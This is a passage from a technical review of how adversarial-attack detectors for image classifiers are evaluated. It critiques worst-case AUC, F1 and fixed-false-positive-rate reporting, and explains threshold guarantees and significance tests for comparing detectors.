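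LID's largest fall looks exaggerated. At the highest limit on the sum of pixel changes, its AUC was 83.8% on the hardest single version and 54.9% in the worst case. The four versions fooled the network on 95%, 62%, 70% and 54% of images, and LID's AUCs on them were 84.6%, 85.0%, 93.3% and 83.8%. Even if LID's errors never overlapped, those figures would imply a worst-case AUC of at least about 61%, so the individual and combined scores are not fully consistent.

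A worst-case score can also be higher than a score on one attack, because dropping failed attacks changes which images count. In the table above, feature squeezing has a worst-case AUC of 75.4% but an AUC of 73.5% on the Gini version alone. If the Gini version fails on an image and the other versions succeed, the image is missing from the Gini test but still counts in the worst-case test, where the detector may catch every remaining version.

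Adding or removing a single attack can change the conclusion drawn from a worst-case score. NSS had worst-case AUCs of 96.0% and 97.3% on two groups of FGSM, BIM and PGD attacks with maximum changes of 0.0625 and 0.25. In the group at 0.125, which also included Square Attack, its AUC was 9.4%. A worst-case score should therefore be reported with a full list of the attacks used.

### Combining detectors for the worst case

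*A Minimax Approach Against Multi-Armed Adversarial Attacks Detection* (Granese, Romanelli and colleagues, 2023) tries to improve worst-case scores by combining four small neural networks. Each network takes the base network's class scores as features and was trained on one of the four versions of PGD. For each input, the method averages the four networks' probabilities, using the weights that minimise the average's largest divergence from any of them.

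With this rule, only the highest and lowest probabilities affect the result. If three networks give a probability of 0 and the fourth gives 0.9, a plain average is 0.23, while this rule gives 0.41. A single high probability therefore counts for more, which suits a test where missing one attack means failure.

The combined detector had a higher AUC than NSS in 19 of 24 attack groups on CIFAR-10. Its largest gain was on the group with Square Attack, where its AUC was 88.9%, against 9.4% for NSS. That group has a maximum change of 0.125. Granese and colleagues had trained their own four networks at that strength but NSS at 0.03125, so the comparison at 0.125 favoured the combined detector. At 0.03125, NSS was slightly ahead, with 83.0% against 82.3%.

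Granese and colleagues say that their method does better than NSS on all attacks limited by the L2 norm, but on C&W its AUC was 53.4%, compared with 56.4% for NSS. The two detectors also use different features, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from combining classifiers.

*Optimal Zero-Shot Detector for Multi-Armed Attacks* (Granese, Romanelli and Piantanida, 2024) adds a bound on the error for a new attack. The error is at most the error on known attacks, plus a measure of how much the new attack's images differ from those of the known attacks, plus a term for any disagreement about the correct labels. Because the measure of difference can be as large as 2 and an error rate cannot exceed 1, the bound is informative only when the new attack closely resembles the known ones, and nobody can check that in advance.

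### Attackers who know the detector

None of the tests so far involves an attacker who adapts to the detector. In a detector-aware attack, the attacker knows the detector and tries to evade it while also fooling the base network. A detector with a high AUC in ordinary tests can perform worse than chance against such attacks.

*Learning to Verify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, November 2026) proposed a detector meant to withstand these attacks. It uses a second full-sized network, the verifier, which starts as a copy of the base network and then trains on attacks aimed at it. The detector rejects an input if the verifier gives a low probability to the base network's chosen label. Training also uses "activation signatures", patterns that distinguish genuine members of a class from attacked images that the network mistakes for members.

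Vashagh and Razavi-Far attacked this detector and four simpler ones, aiming each attack at the detector under test. These are the AUCs, in per cent:

| Detector | CIFAR-10 | SVHN | STL-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Verifier | 79.1 | 80.8 | 79.9 |
| Logistic regression on activations | 3.0 | 8.3 | 37.0 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.6 | 16.2 | 11.8 |
| Energy, a score from all class outputs | 1.9 | 7.0 | 1.2 |
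| Confidence in the predicted class | 2.7 | 9.1 | 1.6 |

All four simpler detectors scored below 50% on every dataset, so they usually ranked attacked images as more normal than benign ones. The verifier did far better, but it still missed between 51% and 57% of successful attacks at a threshold that flagged about 5% of benign images. Each of the other detectors missed at least 96.9% at similar thresholds.

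The comparison is better evidence about training than about the verifier's design. Only the verifier had trained on detector-aware attacks, and when Vashagh and Razavi-Far removed those attacks from its training, its AUC on CIFAR-10 fell from 81.7% to 1.0%. They did not train the logistic regression on similar attacks, so it is unclear how much of the gap would remain if they had.

The signatures did not improve detection either. A version without them had the higher AUC in all eight comparisons on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On the main attack, it scored 83.2% on CIFAR-10 and 85.5% on SVHN, compared with 79.1% and 80.5% for the version with signatures. The signatures mainly improved how accurately the verifier labelled clean images. If the full method had been compared only with older detectors, a gain that came from the rest of the training would have seemed to come from the signatures.

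The verifier's advantage also depended on the type of attack. On CIFAR-10, it had an AUC of 64.5% on a detector-aware attack similar to C&W, and it caught 4.4% of the successful attacks while flagging 5.6% of benign images. On STL-10, its AUC on the same kind of attack was 87.9%, and it caught 62.4% of the successful attacks.

Ben Hmida and colleagues have not tested NeuroTrace against detector-aware attacks and list this as a next step. Granese and colleagues argued in 2024 that using several detectors would make such attacks more demanding, but left that idea for later work.

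## How large must a difference in AUC or F1 be to count?

A rise in AUC or F1 counts if it means fewer missed attacks or fewer false alarms at a threshold someone would use, and if it is unlikely to be due to chance. The size of the rise alone doesn't show whether it meets either condition.

### What AUC hides

AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%, although few operators could tolerate more than a small percentage of false positives. Suppose detector A scores half of all attacks above every benign input and can't distinguish the other half from benign inputs. Its AUC is 0.75. Detector B scores every attack above the same 80% of benign inputs and below the other 20%, for an AUC of 0.80. At a false-positive rate of 5%, A catches 52.5% of attacks and B catches none. B catches more attacks than A only at false-positive rates above 20%.

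Some real detectors behave much like detector B. Against a detector-aware attack similar to C&W on SVHN, the verifier in *Learning to Verify* had an AUC of 71.5% but caught only 2.4% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 5%, fewer than the 5% that random scores would have caught. Against PGD on the same dataset, its AUC was about nine points higher, and it caught 41.7%.

AUC and the detection rate at a fixed false-positive rate can also rank attacks differently when AUC is nearly perfect. Ben Hmida and colleagues report that NeuroTrace's AUC rises from 99.45% on FGSM to 99.56% on PGD and 99.68% on APGD-DLR, while its detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate falls from 91.0% to 90.5% and 89.0%. However, each attack was tested on only 200 benign and 200 attacked images, so the gap between 91.0% and 89.0% is four images, and the reversed order may be due to chance.

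### What F1 hides

F1 depends on how common attacks are, because precision does. If a share π of all inputs are attacks, then

precision = π · TPR / (π · TPR + (1 − π) · FPR)

where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. Here is what happens when a detector with a TPR of 95% and an FPR of 5% screens 100,000 inputs:

| | Half are attacks | One in 1,000 is an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
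| Attacks caught | 47,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 2,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 95% | 1.9% |
| F1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |

The detector is the same in both columns. In the second, only one alarm in 54 is genuine, so whoever reviews the alarms would probably soon stop checking them.

F1 on a balanced test set also understates the benefit of fewer false alarms. Suppose a new second-stage classifier still catches 95% of attacks but cuts the FPR from 5% to 0.1%. On the balanced set, F1 rises from 0.95 to 0.97, which looks like a minor gain. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, the same change raises F1 from 0.04 to 0.64.

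Nobody knows in advance how common attacks will be. TPR and FPR don't depend on the attack rate, so if a paper reports both, readers can calculate precision and F1 for the rate they expect.

### Detection at a fixed false-positive rate

A more useful comparison is to set each detector's threshold to allow the same small share of false alarms, then measure how many attacks each one catches. Wan and Yang (2026) compared eight detectors for CLIP this way in *VoteAlign*, with a target FPR of 0.1%. They set the thresholds on 50,000 benign photographs and counted false alarms on 100,000 others. They tested every detector on the same attacked images and counted only attacks that fooled CLIP.

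These are the results for three of the detectors on 40-step PGD. GeoLID combines LID scores with logistic regression, and TTP measures how padding the image changes CLIP's response. VoteAlign averages the scores of three small classifiers and flags an image only if a linear support vector machine also flags it.

| Detector | Attacks caught | False alarms in 100,000 | Precision with one attack per 1,000 |
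| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GeoLID | 22.3% | 96 | 19% |
| TTP | 95.6% | 89 | 52% |
| VoteAlign | 99.97% | 27 | 79% |

VoteAlign would lead TTP by about 2 points of F1 on balanced data, but by about 21 points if one input in 1,000 were an attack.

GeoLID adapts a detector whose published results look far better. *GeoDetect* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reported an AUC of 99.3% for LID with logistic regression on ImageNet photographs. To catch 95% of attacks, the detector had to flag 1.9% of benign images, so its precision would be about 5% if one input in 1,000 were an attack.

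The two tests are not directly comparable because Hasanebrahimi and colleagues used a different version of CLIP, let the attack change each pixel by up to 8/255 instead of 3/255, and trained on far more examples than the 256 pairs used for GeoLID. The results also need not conflict. If 0.7% of benign images scored higher than every attack and the rest scored lower, a detector would have an AUC of 99.3% and still detect no attacks at an FPR of 0.1%.

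Partial AUC averages the TPR over a short range of false-positive rates, so it doesn't depend on a single threshold. Wan and Yang used the range from 0 to 0.1% and trained every part of their detector ten times. Averaging the three small classifiers gave a partial AUC of 99.59%, compared with 99.46% for the linear support vector machine. But with at most 30 false alarms in 100,000, the support vector machine missed an average of 0.9 of the 3,066 attacks, while the averaged classifiers missed 3.0. The two ROC curves therefore cross even within this narrow range. Wan and Yang chose the thresholds for the second comparison on the test images, so it is weaker evidence about new images.

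Measuring TPR at a low FPR meaningfully requires enough benign images. With 200, an FPR of 1% is two images and an FPR of 0.1% is a fifth of one. The calculation can also fail. For two attacks on malware detectors, Ben Hmida and colleagues list an AUC of 100% but a TPR of 0.0% at an FPR of 1%. An AUC of 100% means perfect separation, so the TPR should also be 100%, and they warn that the measure is unreliable in such cases.

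### Setting the threshold

When a detector's threshold is set so that 5% of held-out benign images exceed it, the true FPR is about as likely to be above 5% as below it. Tong, Feng and Li (2016), in *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, simulated this method 1,000 times with about 500 benign inputs each time, and the true FPR was above 5% in roughly half of the runs. Cross-validation did no better.

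Tong and colleagues fix this by choosing a slightly stricter threshold. They sort the scores of n benign inputs that the classifier has not trained on and use the k-th lowest as the threshold. The chance that the true FPR exceeds the target α is then at most

Σ C(n, j) · (1 − α)ʲ · αⁿ⁻ʲ, summing over j = k to n

The rule is to take the smallest k that keeps this sum below a chosen tolerance, such as 5%. It works with any classifier that outputs a score, including logistic regression and random forests, and Wan and Yang used it for all their detectors. With 50,000 benign images and a target of 0.1%, about 38 images may score above the threshold, compared with 50 if the threshold were simply set at the top 0.1% of scores.

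If even the highest benign score is too low a threshold to give the guarantee, no other score in the sample can, as *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) points out. This sets a minimum number of benign images, shown here for a tolerance of 5%:

| Target FPR | Benign images needed |
| --- | --- |
| 5% | 59 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* uses 100 benign images to set its threshold for a 2% false-positive rate, and says this ensures that at most 2% of clean images are flagged. A sample of 100 is too small to ensure that. If the threshold is the usual 98th percentile of the benign scores, the true false-positive rate would exceed 2% about two times in three.

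The guarantee also covers only benign inputs like those in the sample. Wan and Yang set GeoLID's threshold on ImageNet for an FPR of 0.5%, but with that threshold the detector flagged 57% of benign satellite photographs. Resetting the threshold on satellite images lowered the FPR to 0.2%, but the detection rate fell from 84% to 29%.

### No errors is not an error rate of zero

A detector that makes no errors on 400 images may still have a true error rate of up to 0.75%. At that rate, it would classify 400 images without an error 5% of the time, so 0.75% is the upper 95% confidence limit. For n images without an error, the limit is 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

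If the 400 images are half benign and half attacked, the upper limit on the FPR is 1.5%, because it is based on only 200 images. With one attack per 1,000 inputs, an FPR of 1.5% would make about 15 of every 16 alarms false. A detector can therefore get a perfect score on this test and still be close to useless in some settings. Showing that the FPR is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 benign images without a false alarm.

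Larger tests give much tighter limits even when the detector makes some errors. VoteAlign's 27 false alarms in 100,000 images put the upper limit on its FPR at 0.037%.

AUC has sampling error too. For an AUC of 90%, a standard approximation by James Hanley and Barbara McNeil gives the following standard errors. The last two columns show how far apart two AUCs near 90% must be for the difference to be significant at the 5% level.

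| Benign and attacked images, each | Standard error | Different test images | Same test images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 200 | 1.6 points | 4.4 points | 2.0 points |
| 1,000 | 0.7 points | 2.0 points | 0.9 points |
| 5,000 | 0.3 points | 0.9 points | 0.4 points |

The last column assumes a correlation of 0.8 between the two detectors' measured AUCs, because an image that is hard for one detector is often hard for the other. Comparing detectors on the same images halves the difference needed to count.

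### Counting multiLID's gain in images

On a balanced test set, the gap between a detector's F1 score and 100% is roughly the share of images it gets wrong. With 400 test images, a rise from 98% to 100% is a difference of about eight images, and a rise from 99.9% to 100% is a difference of less than one.

Lorenz and colleagues describe "a balanced test set of 400 images for each attack" for multiLID, but their test sets may have had closer to 800 images. Their training set has 1,600 clean and 1,600 attacked images after an 80:20 split, which would leave 400 of each kind for testing. In their comparison with other detectors, all but one of the true-negative rates from their own runs are whole multiples of 1/380, as they would be with about 380 benign test images.

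This is what the random forest added to logistic regression on multiLID, in images, for either size of test set:

| Condition | F1 with logistic regression | Errors removed, 400 images | Errors removed, 800 images |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| C&W, CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 98.0% | 8 | 16 |
| DeepFool, ImageNet | 98.3% | 7 | 14 |
| DeepFool, CIFAR-100, wide residual network | 98.5% | 6 | 12 |
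| C&W, ImageNet | 99.1% | 4 | 7 |
| Five others, each | 99.9% | Less than 1 | Less than 1 |
| All 30 conditions together | 99.8% | 26 of 12,000 | 53 of 24,000 |

The numbers after "±" in the multiLID results are variances, so LID's AUC of "91.2±63.6" on C&W images from CIFAR-10 has a standard deviation of about 8 points, as mentioned earlier. With three draws, the usual 95% interval for the average would extend about 20 points either way, more than the 8.8 points by which multiLID beat LID on these images.

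The forest's own results read "100.0±0.0". Three draws without an error do not remove the uncertainty, particularly if the draws overlap.

### Comparing two classifiers on the same inputs

McNemar's test uses only the images that one classifier gets right and the other gets wrong. It tests whether one classifier is right on more of these images than chance would explain.

Suppose logistic regression makes 20 errors on 400 images and a random forest makes 12. If the forest corrects eight errors and adds none, the p-value is 0.008, which is the probability of a split at least that uneven if the two classifiers were equally accurate. If it corrects 18 errors but makes 10 new ones, the p-value is 0.18. Accuracy rises by two percentage points in both cases, but only the first result is good evidence that the forest is better.

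When a classifier makes no errors, readers can run this test from the published scores alone. On photographs of textures, VoteAlign caught every attack and TTP caught 95%. The percentages suggest there were 100 attacks, so VoteAlign caught five that TTP missed, and TTP caught none that VoteAlign missed, which gives a p-value of 0.06. On the main PGD test, VoteAlign missed one attack and TTP missed 136, a difference far larger than chance would plausibly produce.

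Attacked and benign images should have separate tests, because a classifier can reduce misses by raising more false alarms.

The DeLong test compares the AUCs of two detectors. For each attacked image, it computes the share of benign images that score lower, and for each benign image, the share of attacked images that score higher. It then subtracts one detector's share from the other's for every image. The spread of these differences gives the standard error of the gap in AUC.

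DeLong's test treats attacked and benign images as independent samples, which they are not if each attacked image is a copy of a benign one. A bootstrap over source images avoids this problem. The researcher draws photographs at random with replacement until there are as many as in the original test set, keeping every noisy or attacked copy with its photograph. The researcher then calculates the difference between the detectors on this sample, repeats the draw and the calculation a few thousand times, and takes the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The method works for F1, AUC and detection at a fixed FPR.

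The bootstrap fails for perfect scores. If a detector made no errors, every resample also has none, and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. The 3/n limit is the right one to use in that case.

### Retraining and rerunning the attack

All these tests treat the trained detectors as fixed. They show whether one particular forest beats one particular logistic regression, but not whether forests would usually do so if someone repeated the training.

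A detector's results can vary a good deal with its training data. When Wan and Yang trained their linear support vector machine on ten different resamples of the training pairs, it raised 47.8 false alarms on average, with a standard deviation of 9.5. A single run could easily have made it look 20% better or worse. Attacks with random starting points, such as PGD, also vary from run to run, and so do base networks.

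Three runs are common but leave a lot of uncertainty. On CIFAR-10, the verifier from *Learning to Verify* had an AUC against PGD 4.1 points higher without activation signatures than with them. Over three seeds (starting points for the random choices in training), the standard deviation was 0.5 points without signatures and 2.2 with them. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the 95% interval for the difference is about −1 to +9 points. The paper used the same seeds for both versions, so the seed-by-seed differences might give a narrower interval, but it doesn't report results for each seed.

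### Results from several datasets

Another kind of test checks whether one classifier tends to beat another across datasets. *Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Demšar, 2006) recommends the Wilcoxon signed-ranks test for comparing two classifiers. It ranks the datasets by the size of the difference between the two classifiers' scores, ignoring which scored higher, then adds up the ranks of the datasets each classifier won.

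In Demšar's example, tuning a decision-tree method raised its AUC on 10 of 14 datasets, lowered it on two and left two unchanged. In the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, the ranks add up to 93 in favour of tuning and 12 against. The improvement is significant at the 5% level because the smaller sum is no more than 21, the critical value for 14 datasets.

For three or more classifiers, Demšar recommends the Friedman test. It ranks the classifiers on each dataset and checks whether their average ranks differ more than expected by chance. If they do, follow-up tests identify which classifiers differ.

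Ranks limit the influence of any single dataset, whereas a plain average lets one huge gain outweigh several small losses. Similarly, two rows of the ImageNet cross-attack matrix accounted for nearly half of the forest's average gain on new attacks.

The sample size in these tests is the number of datasets, however many images each one has. If a classifier beats another on all three datasets, the two-sided p-value is 0.25, because two equally good classifiers would produce a clean sweep for one or the other in two of the eight possible outcomes. Winning on all of five datasets gives 0.06, and on all of six gives 0.03. The multiLID study used three datasets, so no rank test across them could have reached the 5% level, whatever the scores.

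### Cells that are not independent

Many of the 30 multiLID conditions overlap too much to count as separate datasets. The six attacks on any one network draw on the same collection of photographs, and several of the attacks are nearly the same. A forest that happens to suit that network's activations may therefore win all six conditions.

When n results have an average correlation of ρ, they carry about as much information as n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent results. Six attacks with a correlation of 0.8 therefore count as 1.2 independent results. The 30 conditions would then count as about six, or fewer, since two of the networks were trained on CIFAR-10 and two on CIFAR-100.

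The verifier did better without signatures in all eight comparisons, which covered four attacks on each of two datasets. If the comparisons were independent, eight wins out of eight would have a two-sided p-value of 0.008. But three of the four attacks gave almost identical AUCs on CIFAR-10, between 83.2% and 83.4%, and all four targeted the same trained verifiers. The results are closer to two wins out of two, which would have a p-value of 0.5.

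### Many comparisons

Testing 30 conditions at the 5% level produces 1.5 false positives on average if the two classifiers are equally good. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one would be 79%. The Bonferroni correction divides the level by the number of tests, so each of the 30 would need a p-value below 0.0017. Holm's method is less strict but still keeps the chance of any false positive to at most 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/30, the next with 0.05/29, and so on, stopping at the first p-value that misses its threshold. Both methods remain valid when the tests are correlated.

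Whether any of multiLID's 30 gains survives the correction depends on the size of the test set, which is unclear. The forest made no errors, so McNemar's test depends only on how many errors the forest removed. With 400 test images, the largest gain is a split of about 8 to 0 (p = 0.008), and none of the 30 gains survives. With 800 images, the splits in the three best conditions are about 16, 14 and 12 to 0, and all three survive. Even then, the test would rule out only luck in the choice of test images, not leakage, which would produce equally small p-values.

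The number of comparisons should include unreported ones, such as those involving classifiers that the researchers tried and dropped. Demšar surveyed five years of papers from a leading machine-learning conference and found that only a few each year corrected for multiple comparisons.

### What to report

With the following details, readers can judge for themselves whether a gain counts:

| Item | What to give |
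| --- | --- |
| Test set | Numbers of source photographs, benign images and successful attacks |
| Errors | Missed attacks and false alarms as counts, for each attack |
| Detection rate | TPR at a fixed FPR such as 1% or 0.1%, with the FPR measured on test images |
| Threshold | How many separate benign images set it, and where they came from |
| AUC and F1 | Both, with the share of attacks in the test set |
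| Gain | The difference on the same inputs, with a 95% interval |
| Repetitions | Number of training runs, attack runs and base networks, with standard deviations labelled as such |
| Datasets | Separate results for each, and how many are independent |
| Comparisons | How many the researchers made, including unpublished ones, and the correction |
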